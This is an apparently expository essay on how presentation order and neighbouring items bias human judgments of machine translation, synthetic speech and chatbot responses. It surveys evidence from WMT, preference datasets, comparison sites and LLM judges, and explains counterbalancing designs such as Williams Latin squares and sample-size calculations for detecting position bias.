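In 2006, WMT annotators scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. They used these scales inconsistently, so over the next two years the organisers switched to having annotators rank five systems' translations of the same sentence. A system's rank then depended partly on which translations it appeared beside, because it lost more often beside a human translation and won more often beside a poor one.

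In 2017, WMT made direct assessment its main format. Annotators see one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and score it from 0 to 100. They no longer see competing translations together, but the previous segment can still affect the score.

In newer formats, annotators highlight each error and grade it as minor or major. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they also choose a category for each error, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they don't choose categories, and they give the overall score themselves. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that WMT's professional annotators used ESA for all but two language pairs in 2025. For 2026, WMT planned to have annotators compare systems directly again (WMT, 2026). That year's human evaluation contains 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems (*In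 the Blind*, 2026).

| Format | Order effects it invites |
|---|---|
| Ranking five translations | Place in the list, and the quality of the other four |
| Scoring segments in random order | Quality of the previous segment, often from another system |
| Scoring segments in document order | Quality of earlier segments from the same system |
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | Knowledge of the source text from a translation read earlier |
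| Judging several translations side by side | Place on the screen, and the quality of the neighbours |

### What WMT shuffles

In 2018, each task contained 100 segments in random order, with about the same proportion from every system. A lenient annotator therefore helped every system about equally.

That year, two research groups challenged a claim that machine translation had become as good as human translation. They found that the two no longer appeared equal once they accounted for context and other factors, such as the annotators' expertise. A sentence can look correct by itself but be wrong in its document, for example if it uses a different name for something the translation has already mentioned. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) cites a study of film subtitles in which 7% of pairs of consecutive sentences looked good separately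 but not together.

In 2019, WMT therefore began keeping sentences in document order, but it still shuffled the documents. Annotators scored one system's translation of a document segment by segment and then gave the whole document a score, as *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) describes. From 2020, some annotators could see the full document and change their earlier scores, though they rarely did. In 2022, WMT shortened the documents to excerpts of about ten segments and tried to have annotators judge every system on the same excerpts.

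Document order lets annotators notice inconsistent terms and pronouns, but it also makes neighbouring scores dependent on each other. If an early mistake makes an annotator distrust the rest of a document, ten scores from that document contain less information than ten independent scores.

### One bad sentence lowers later scores

Knowles and Lo measured this dependence using WMT's quality checks from 2022. To see whether annotators were paying attention, the organisers had replaced a few words with unrelated text in some segments of a document and left the other segments unchanged. The same annotators also scored the original document, so the researchers could compare the two scores for each unchanged segment.

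Annotators scored an unchanged segment an average of 1.9 points lower than in the original document if it came after a damaged one (8,924 pairs of scores). They scored segments that came before any damage 0.26 points higher (2,378 pairs). The most common change was zero in both groups, so the 1.9-point average reflects larger drops in a minority of cases. One annotator gave a segment 100 in the original document and 67 after three damaged segments, but scored later segments within a point of their original scores.

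This is assimilation, which Mathur and colleagues also found in translation ratings. However, the effect didn't appear for translations from English into Japanese or in comparable data from 2021. The damaged segments were also extremely bad, with most scores near zero, so ordinary errors probably have less influence.

It is also unclear how much of the 1.9-point difference is bias. The WMT organisers introduced document context so that annotators would consider the surrounding sentences, and a segment may fit a damaged document less well than its original one. Either way, the lower scores are unfair to a system if the organisers happened to damage more of its documents. Knowles and Lo recommend excluding all scores from damaged documents from the system averages.

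### How a weak competitor can change the ranking

Suppose system A's translations deserve 72 points on average and system B's deserve 70. A always follows a strong competitor worth 90, and B always follows a weak one worth 40. If contrast pushes each score away from the previous one by 5% of the difference, the scores become

A: 72 + 0.05 × (72 − 90) = 71.1

B: 70 + 0.05 × (70 − 40) = 71.5.

B now ranks above A. If both systems follow each competitor half the time, A gets 72.35 and B gets 70.25, which restores the correct order. Assimilation of the same strength would have given A 72.9 and B 68.5 in the original arrangement, exaggerating A's lead.

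The ranking can change even if annotators judge every translation perfectly. WMT's official rankings in these years used standardised scores,

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the raw score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the annotator's scores. Suppose one annotator scores equal numbers of translations from A and the strong competitor, and another does the same for B and the weak one. If every translation gets exactly the score its system deserves, the mean and standard deviation are 81 and 9 for A's annotator, and 55 and 15 for B's. A's standardised score is then −1 and B's is +1. The formula corrects for lenient and harsh annotators, but it can't distinguish a harsh annotator from one who received poor translations.

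Document order makes such imbalances more likely. A task of about 100 segments has room for only a few documents, so it often can't include every system. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) reports a simulation, using data from 2018 to 2020, that removed the scores for human translations and recalculated the rankings. The order of the remaining systems changed in 18 of 25 rankings from document-order evaluations, compared with 4 of 21 from random-order evaluations. Removing the best system instead changed 17 of the document-order rankings and none of the random-order ones.

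Many of these changes only swapped systems that were nearly tied. But removing the human translations also changed which systems differed significantly in 12 of the document-order rankings and one of the random-order rankings. Since the raw scores stayed the same, the simulation shows a problem with standardising and does not test whether annotators react to strong or weak competitors.

One remedy is to have all annotators score a shared set of segments and use only those scores to calculate m and s. Any difference between annotators' averages must then come from the annotators. In 2022, WMT collected such a set for six language pairs, with up to 100 different segments in each. One annotator gave no score below 52, while most others who judged the same translations gave some scores below 25.

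### Several translations on one screen

By the time annotators read the second of several translations on a screen, they know the source text and its difficult passages, so they may work faster or notice more errors.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time or in two side by side. Annotators should mark the same error the same way in both translations, and they did so more often when they saw the two side by side. The share of errors appearing in both translations that they marked consistently rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German.

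The order of the experiment may explain some of this improvement. The translators marked the translations separately in 2023 and then saw the same ones side by side in 2024, when they had more experience and may have remembered some of the texts. Consistency rose by 18 to 20 percentage points even between translations that had not been shown together. But it rose about twice as much between translations that had been shown together, which is good evidence that the side-by-side format itself helps.

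In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested for effects of position and neighbouring translations. Professional translators judged Japanese translations of 97 English segments by nine machine translation systems and a human. They saw one, two, three or four translations per screen, in shuffled order, and could return to earlier screens. With three translations per screen, they took 53.7 seconds per segment, compared with 77.8 seconds with one. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points, but annotators were no more consistent with themselves.

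Scores varied very little with position on the screen. The researchers measured the influence of neighbours by comparing scores for the same system's output on different screens. A stronger neighbour lowered the score by 0.5 points on average, a contrast effect. Similarity between the translations made almost no difference.

Half a point is small compared with most of the gaps between systems, but with three translations per screen, two of the systems were only 0.1 points apart. Choosing at random which systems' translations appear together prevents most unfairness. The best system is still shown with slightly weaker competitors than the other systems are, because it is never compared with itself, but this should widen its lead without changing the ranking.

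WMT's plan for 2026 gradually reduces how often annotators see the weaker systems, so the systems they see late in the campaign will have stronger neighbours. If annotators score a system lower when its neighbours are stronger (a contrast effect), weak systems will benefit slightly, because more of their scores will come from the early period, when their neighbours are weaker.

Annotators may still be able to tell which source produced a translation when the columns are shuffled. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), annotators sometimes recognised a source by recurring choices, such as leaving foreign names untranslated, and could then favour or penalise it whichever column it appeared in.

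It is difficult to test human translation judges by showing them the same pair in both orders, because they may remember it. *FiRE* (2026) therefore tested position bias only in AI judges. Randomly assigning half the annotators to each order would avoid the memory problem. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), reversing the order made no significant difference to AI judges' decisions, but we can't infer from this how people would react.

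### Speech scores depend on the other voices

In listening tests of synthetic speech, a recording's score can depend on the other recordings in the test. Listeners usually rate recordings one at a time from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They tend to use the whole scale whether the recordings are mostly good or mostly bad, a habit called range-equalizing bias.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with ratings of 187 systems, including some natural voices. They then ran new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11, using different listeners each time. The top 11 received no ratings of 1 in the original test but many in the test of only those 11. One system's average fell by 1.28 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each original average came from 304 ratings, but differences between the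 groups of listeners may have contributed.

The narrower tests were better at separating good systems. Among the top 11 systems, the number of significantly different pairs rose from 2 in the original test to 25 in the smallest. More data can't explain all of this increase, because the test with 93 systems found 11 such pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original.

The ranking of the top 11 systems also changed considerably. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.83 in the test with 93 systems and 0.31 in the test with only those 11. However, the two pairs that had originally differed significantly kept their order, so most of the changes were among systems that had not differed significantly in the original test.

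Researchers should compare speech systems within one test. Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, received an average rating of 4.53 in a 2018 study, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these studies differ in many ways, but stronger competitors may explain some of the decline.

### Judging other generated text

Studies of generated text often leave out basic details of their evaluations, so it is hard to know how many control for order. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) noted in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* how much evaluation methods varied. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually checked 284 recent papers on longer texts, such as summaries and dialogue, for 20 details, including the annotation interface, the number of annotators and their pay. They counted a detail as reported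 if the paper gave any information about it. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines for annotators. If a paper omits even these, readers are unlikely to learn whether the researchers shuffled the texts for each annotator or used one fixed order.

The choice between rating and comparing texts also matters here. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both formats on 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset by the AI developer Anthropic. Thirty-three computer science students rated each response from 1 to 5 in one task and chose between the two responses in the other. Each pair went to two students, who judged it in both tasks.

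The students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. Agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the format changed many individual answers. Only 60% of a student's direct choices matched the preference implied by that student's own ratings, counting ties as a separate answer. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also mostly differed between formats.

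In the comparisons, the students preferred response A 43% of the time and response B 37% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that this imbalance reflects quality rather than position bias, because the A responses also scored higher in the rating task, with 23% receiving the top mark compared with 16% of the B responses. This is good evidence that the A responses were better on average, but a small position bias could have added to their lead. Reversing the order for one of the two students would have separated the effects of quality and position.

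## How large position bias is in preference data for AI systems

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* has a similar imbalance on a larger scale. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the rest, their answers averaged out to no preference. Response 2 won 53.3% of the 7,118 pairs that had a winner. With that many pairs, chance would rarely move the share more than about 1.2 percentage points from half, so something must have favoured Response 2, though position bias is only one possibility.

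### Better responses or a better position?

NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the lean toward Response 2 could be a recency effect, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. For example, if stronger models won 60% of their comparisons with weaker ones and appeared second two-thirds of the time, annotators with no position bias would choose Response 2 in 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 40% = 53.3% of comparisons, the same share as in the real data.

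Response 2 won 55.6% of the slight preferences but only 51.6% of the stronger ones. If this lean towards Response 2 arose because better models often came second, it should have been at least as large among the stronger preferences, since better models should have won some comparisons by a wide margin. A habit of breaking ties in favour of the second response fits the pattern better. Annotators could not declare a tie, so those who saw little difference may have marked Response 2 as slightly better.

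Tie-breaking doesn't easily explain the helpfulness ratings, though. Annotators scored each response before choosing and could give both the same score, yet Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. We would expect this if the second responses really were better. But the ratings aren't an independent check on the choices, because the same people gave both in the same task. If reading a response last makes it seem better, its rating should rise too.

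Only random assignment or a swap test could settle the question, because either would make the responses in the two positions equally good on average.

### Reversing the order for human judges

The 75 workers in the swap test by Koo and colleagues came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They lived in five mainly English-speaking countries, had each completed more than 10,000 tasks, and had passed a qualification round. They worked in groups of three, and each member of a group judged the same 15 pairs of answers to a single question in both orders. This gave 30 comparisons per worker and 1,125 swap tests in total.

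The 20% of swap tests in which workers chose the same position both times is the rate for only one position, whichever had the higher one. To estimate the average bias, we would also need the rate for the other position. Let F be the share of pairs for which people pick the first position both times, and S the share for which they pick the second both times. When people pick the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so these pairs cancel out. This leaves

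share of choices for the first position − share for the second = F − S.

If F and S are both 20%, there is no average bias. If F is 20% and S is 0, annotators choose the first response 60% of the time. The human result could therefore reflect anything from no average bias to a 60–40 split in favour of either position.

The experiment could also have hidden some bias. Each worker's 30 comparisons all concerned the same question, so a worker who recognised a reversed pair may have repeated the earlier choice. On the other hand, workers earned $2.50 for the set, about 8 cents per comparison, which may have encouraged hasty and inconsistent answers.

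### What other comparisons show

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a larger imbalance in the opposite direction. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Excluding ties, they chose Response A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety.

These annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, wrote a reason for every judgment and checked facts when necessary, so a position bias of this size would be surprising, especially for truthfulness. Differences between the models seem a likelier cause. For example, if researchers pair five models in a fixed order, the first model on the list is Response A in all four of its pairs and the last is Response B in all four. If the list happens to start with the better models, the results will favour Response A. Each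 pair had only one annotator, so the human data contain no reversed pairs that could test this explanation.

The clearest evidence of position bias comes from a comparison of AI voices by Askable, a company that recruits people for user research. Listeners compared samples from 17 AI systems and one human, and Askable randomized the side on which each sample appeared. The right-hand sample won 53.9% of 15,217 comparisons. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the answers weren't fully independent because each session contained 15 to 20 comparisons. The right-hand samples are also unlikely to have been better, because the sides were random.

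Listeners can play only one voice at a time. If most started on the left, they heard the right-hand voice last, and its advantage could be a recency effect like the one in telephone surveys. As in those surveys, the average could come from a strong bias in a few people (here, about 8% of listeners always choosing the right) or a slight bias in most people.

The table shows how often people chose the first or left-hand item when they had a preference:

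| Source | Items | Random sides? | Share for first or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Chatbot responses | Uncertain | 46.7% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Chatbot responses | Uncertain | 58–64%, except for safety |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | Uncertain | 54% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | AI images | Yes | 50.1% |
| Askable | AI voices | Yes | 46.1% |

Only the two results in the table with randomly assigned sides measure position bias directly, and neither involves text. De Langis and colleagues randomized the sides of written responses and found no average lean toward either side, but that result comes only from their blurred display. An average position bias of a few percentage points seems plausible for text, but the evidence doesn't establish its size or direction.

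### What datasets and comparison sites disclose

Public comparison sites collect far more votes than these experiments do. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. LMSYS (2023), the group that started it, released 33,000 conversations collected from April to June 2023. Each record includes the two models' names, the vote, an anonymized user ID and a timestamp.

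Researchers can use user IDs and timestamps to check whether a person keeps choosing one side, or starts to do so late in a long session. However, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), visitors could use the site without registering, so one person may have had several IDs.

The site, later renamed LMArena, released another 140,000 conversations (LMArena, 2025). This data mostly describes sessions rather than people. The main fields include a session ID and each vote's number within its session. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

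LMArena's vote numbers are useful for studying sequences, but a change in a model's score between early and late votes is not good evidence that voters became tired or changed their standards. After each vote, the site passes the winning response to two new models, which continue the conversation. When LMArena included later votes as well as first ones, the scores of Google's Gemini models fell and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash was smaller when the previous winning response had also come from a Gemini model, which suggests that some models are worse at continuing a conversation that another company's model began.

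Votes for "model A" or "model B" can reveal position bias only if researchers also know where A appeared on the screen and how the site chose its place. Researchers can lose this information when they reuse a dataset. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* combined votes from LMArena and two other collections, then assigned the labels A and B at random. The nearly even split between A and B in its human votes is therefore not evidence about position bias.

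Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a site where people chat with one model. The site sometimes adds a second model's response and asks the user to compare the two. Users can vote "left preferred" or "right preferred". Scale AI's ranking model includes a constant that could capture a general advantage for one side, but Scale AI doesn't report its value. It also withholds the votes from outsiders to prevent developers from tailoring their models to the ranking, which is reasonable, but it could publish the constant without releasing any votes.

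On the same site, the side of the screen may not determine reading order. Both responses appear gradually as the models write them, so users may finish reading the faster one first. Users tended to prefer the slower response, and Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. A recency effect could also contribute, because people may read the slower response last.

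Some sites disclose that they randomize which side each option appears on. In Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench*, for example, listeners hear two voices in randomized left/right order and choose the one that sounds more human. But readers can't tell how large any position bias was unless the site also reports how often each side won. Askable published these win rates for its voices, and other sites could do the same without revealing anything about individual users.

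### Inconsistency beyond order

An annotator's answer can also change for reasons other than order. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people sometimes answer without having a real preference, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. In the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot responses, they found that one annotator gave the same routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

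Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. If these results hold up, inconsistency makes the combined labels more lenient rather than averaging out.

Annotators scored each item separately, and the researchers checked whether scores differed on the same or similar items instead of reversing the order of a pair, so this large effect isn't an estimate of position bias. Order may have contributed, since a repeated item can follow a different item each time. But the analysis doesn't separate the influence of order from other possible causes, such as inattention, sensitivity to wording, a change of mind, or fatigue and other temporary states.

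Removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some close majorities, so 18.6% should be compared with that baseline. The link between inconsistency and leniency may also come partly from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Someone who rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely have two ratings that far apart, so harsh annotators may look more consistent than they are.

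Ghafouri and colleagues recommend varying the presentation order to detect satisficing, and repeating items across sessions to find people who have no stable opinion. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or timing information these tests need. Even a small set of repeated items would help, and developers could add one without paying for every judgment twice.

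### People compared with automated judges

Memory doesn't complicate swap tests of automated judges. Mikhailov and colleagues ran these tests on twelve judges, using the same response pairs that people had annotated. On average, the judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders for 4.2%.

| Judge | First both times | Second both times | Same verdict after swap | Average lean |
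|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 48 points to first |
| Average of twelve judges | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% | 14 points to first |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% | 7 points to second |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% | 1 point to first |

The average lean is the share of choices for the first position minus the share for the second, with ties counting as neither. It can be close to zero even when a judge often changes its verdict. Qwen3-32B, for example, had an average lean of 1 percentage point but kept the same verdict in only 68.1% of comparisons. All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

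Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found much higher rates in a harder task. Four LLM judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles and had to choose a winner. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, they picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. The summaries were similar in length and content, so the judges had little besides position to tell them apart.

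The position judges favoured depended on the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position in both orders about 52 times as often as it picked the second. When the article came last, it picked the second position 3.6 times as often as the first. Letting judges declare a tie and having them consider each criterion before deciding reduced order-related disagreement by 44% to 65%.

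Other research finds that position matters most when the responses are similar in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 automated judges in *Judging the Judges* and found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between two responses but only weakly on their length. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4's position bias almost disappeared when one model was much better than the other. These results are also a reason to expect more position bias from human annotators as chatbots become harder to tell apart, although the human evidence doesn't yet test this.

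Comparisons between people and automated judges often mix different measures. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes its 5.1-point gap as small beside position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. But the human figure is an average lean toward one position, while the judges' figures come from reversing pairs and counting how often the choice followed the position. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the first position both times for 15 pairs, the second both times for 5, and the same response both times for the other 80. Its choice follows the position in 20% of pairs, but it picks the first position 55% of the time and the second 45%, an average lean of 10 points.

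People's average position bias doesn't look much smaller than that of the strongest automated judges. People favoured the second response by 5.1 points in NVIDIA's data, if position caused the whole gap, and the response on the right by 7.8 points in Askable's. Both gaps are smaller than the 14-point average for the twelve automated judges, but similar to GPT-5's 7 points and larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1 point. Because the tasks and the rules for ties differed, a fair comparison would require people and automated judges to see the same pairs in both orders.

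## Designs that balance order

Counterbalancing assigns orders so that each item appears equally often in each position. Annotators may still be as biased as before, but the bias helps each item about as often as it hurts it. Counterbalancing also doesn't rely on annotators to correct themselves. This is useful because warning piano judges and interviewers about order effects had no clear benefit.

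### Choosing the order of a pair

The simplest method is independent random order, in which a computer picks a new random order each time an annotator sees a pair. Across 10,000 comparisons of two models, each model will usually come first in 49% to 51% of them. Balance is much less reliable for a single pair. If four annotators judge it, there is a one in eight chance that they all see the same order, and only a three in eight chance of an even split. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, give a similar warning about medical imaging experiments with few observers.

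Exact half-and-half assignment removes the imbalance from the dataset as a whole. To compare models X and Y 200 times, a project shuffles a list of 100 "X first" and 100 "Y first" entries and works through it. The extra work is mostly bookkeeping, because the project has to replace any lost judgment with another in the same presentation order. However, if only one annotator judges each pair, the label still contains whatever bias that annotator had.

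Showing each order to a different person also balances every pair, but it takes at least two judgments per pair. If the two people disagree, their judgments alone can't show why. If every annotator prefers A with probability 0.73 in either order, two annotators will disagree about 39% of the time without any order effect.

Showing both orders to the same person is the most informative design per person, because differences in taste no longer add noise to the measured bias. Suppose half of all annotators firmly prefer A, the other half firmly prefer B, and nobody has a position bias. If 50 people see A first and another 50 see B first, the difference between the two groups' shares of votes for A has a standard error of 10 percentage points, because the number of people who prefer A varies by chance between groups. If 50 people instead judge the pair in both orders, each picks the same response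 twice, so the measured bias is zero.

### Memory of the first answer

A swap test can understate position effects because annotators may recognise a pair and choose the same response again. Suppose annotators would follow position in 20% of pairs if they remembered none of them. If they remember half of the pairs and repeat their earlier choices, the test will show a position effect in only 10%.

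Radiologists who read a scan twice may also remember it from the first reading. Haygood and colleagues reviewed 110 experiments and found 68 in which memory could have affected the results. Of these, 46 had a gap between readings, with a median of 14 days. Earlier research that they cite found that a gap of two days was too short to prevent memory bias, and that a gap of 50 days eliminated conscious memory of the images. Nobody has established how long annotators remember pairs of chatbot responses.

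*Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* describes a study in which eighteen observers examined scans with and without an extra image showing what had changed since an earlier scan. To balance order, nine observers started without the extra images and nine started with them. The two sessions were more than 30 days apart, and each observer saw the patients in a different random order.

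A long gap between showing a pair and showing it again in reverse order lengthens the study, as *Validation of digital microscopy* points out, and gives people time to change their minds. The project should therefore also repeat some pairs in their original order as a baseline. If annotators choose the same response in 80% of those pairs but only 70% of the reversed ones, order is a likely reason for the difference.

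*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a much shorter gap. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were, and each saw three pairs again in reverse order, at least 12 items later. Depending on the question, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and no rating changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. That is good consistency, but the annotators may have remembered their answers, and because they rated similarity rather than choosing a winner, position could not favour either response.

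### Latin squares for rankings and sessions

With more than two items, reversing the order doesn't fully balance position, because the middle items stay near the middle. A Latin square is a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. If each row is one annotator's order, each item appears in each position once.

The easiest Latin square to write down for four items has the rows ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. It balances position but not neighbours, because A follows D in three rows and never follows B or C. If D is excellent, a contrast effect will hurt A more than the other items.

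Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance the preceding item as well. For four items, one such design is:

| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Neighbours in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D | A | C | B | DA, AC, CB |

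Each of the four position columns contains every letter once. Four items form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, and the last column lists each pair once.

The square works because the top row moves forward by one letter (A to B), then two (B to D), then three (D to C, wrapping from D back to A). Each row below shifts every letter forward by one, so it makes the same three moves from a different starting letter.

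A Williams design needs as many orders as there are items if that number is even, and twice as many if it is odd, so six responses need six orders but five need ten. *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) applied Williams designs to consumer tests. Sailer's *williams* function for the statistics program R generates them.

The letters can also stand for batches of comparisons, so that each batch comes early and late in the session equally often across annotators. But as Brooks explains in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*, the order is balanced only across the whole set of annotators, not within one person's sequence. If annotator 3 drops out, the project needs a replacement who follows the same order, CDBA.

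In a Williams design, no item follows itself. This is a limitation when the items are kinds of prompt that recur throughout a session, such as coding, medicine and poetry. Brooks describes a method for building sequences such as AABCCBBACA, in which each of the three kinds (A, B and C) follows every kind, including itself, exactly once.

Counterbalancing can't cancel every carryover effect. *The Problem of Carryover Effects* explains that it controls symmetric ones, where going from A to B has the same effect as going from B to A. Some effects are asymmetric. For example, reading an accurate answer first may reveal a mistake in the second, while reading the mistaken answer first doesn't change how annotators judge the accurate one. Averaging the two orders may then give a different result from what annotators would have said without order effects.

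### Why one shuffled list is not enough

A project that shuffles its items once and gives every annotator the same list uses only one row of a Latin square. The order isn't balanced, and adding annotators doesn't help, as with crowdsourced batches. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could even exploit a shared order to raise a system's score by always placing its translations after good ones.

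Shuffling the texts separately for each annotator solves this problem but may lower agreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator scored texts in a different random order. One annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Since nobody else had the same sequence, such reactions may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. The lower agreement is acceptable here because a shared order would have left the same error in the scores and made it harder to detect.

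### When there are too many items for one person

In an incomplete block design, each annotator judges only some of the items. In a balanced one, every item appears equally often, and so does every pair of items. For example, seven annotators can each rank three of seven responses, using the lists ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC. Each response appears once in each position, and each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one list. Neighbours aren't balanced, though, since B directly follows only A and G.

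With many items, even covering every pair once may be too expensive. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had 130 texts to compare for each claim, or 8,385 possible pairs. Each of the five evaluators received a different random set of 170 pairs, and together they covered about 10% of the total. No two evaluators judged the same pair, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement directly.

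Qiu and colleagues avoided this by having three of their eight annotators judge each of 90 main pairs, while all eight judged three additional pairs.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that for the same number of judgments, a study detects differences between systems more reliably when each annotator judges different documents than when several annotators judge the same ones. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so collecting more judgments of each pair may still be worthwhile when training one.

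### How many comparisons it takes to detect a bias

Balancing the order is useful even if a project is too small to measure position bias. Measuring it takes a surprisingly large amount of data. Suppose the sides are random and annotators choose the first response 52.5% of the time. With n independent comparisons, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To be significant at the 5% level, it must be 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of that, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total:

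0.025 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4/0.025)² = 3,136.

Detecting a bias half as large would take four times as many comparisons. For 90% power, a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4,200 comparisons. With only 500, a project would have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of about 56%, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that annotators are unbiased.

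The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't true if some annotators lean towards the first response and others towards the second. As with annotators who share working conditions, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of comparisons per annotator and ρ is the correlation between one annotator's choices of position. The table uses ρ = 0.02, which means that the rate at which each annotator chooses the first response has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across annotators.

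| Comparisons per annotator | Comparisons needed | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 3,700 | 370 |
| 50 | 6,200 | 124 |
| 200 | 15,600 | 78 |

With fewer than about 63 annotators, no number of comparisons would be enough. In the listening test in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), 106 participants made 30 judgments each, or 3,180 in total. With the same ρ, those would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent judgments.

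Ignoring this clustering can also produce false discoveries. Steen and Markert simulated equally good summarization systems and had three annotators judge all the summaries. Standard tests that treated every judgment as independent found a significant difference about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Precautions besides balancing

Practice items that show the range of quality should reduce the calibration effect, though the evidence is mixed. The previous score influenced reliable translation raters less as they gained experience, but rehearsals made no clear difference to the penalty for pianists who played early. Practice items take little enough effort to be worth including anyway, especially when annotators rate responses one at a time.

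The evidence is better for using repeated control items to find unreliable annotators. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, each batch of 100 contained 70 machine translations, deliberately damaged copies of 10 of them, 10 human translations and 10 repeats. To count as reliable, workers had to score repeats more consistently than they scored a translation and its damaged copy. Workers who failed the checks were also much more influenced by their previous score.

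Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical responses, and annotators gave them the top similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgments. In a preference task that doesn't allow ties, choices between identical responses would reveal position bias directly, although annotators might notice that the responses are identical. These control items also take time, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating items can make people tired and careless.

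The case for shorter sessions is weaker. Scores fell during long grading sessions, but the large study of telephone nurses found no decision fatigue. Breaks may still help by weakening the influence of earlier items, as they seemed to in the grant interviews. Very short sessions could backfire if annotators have to get used to the scale again each time.

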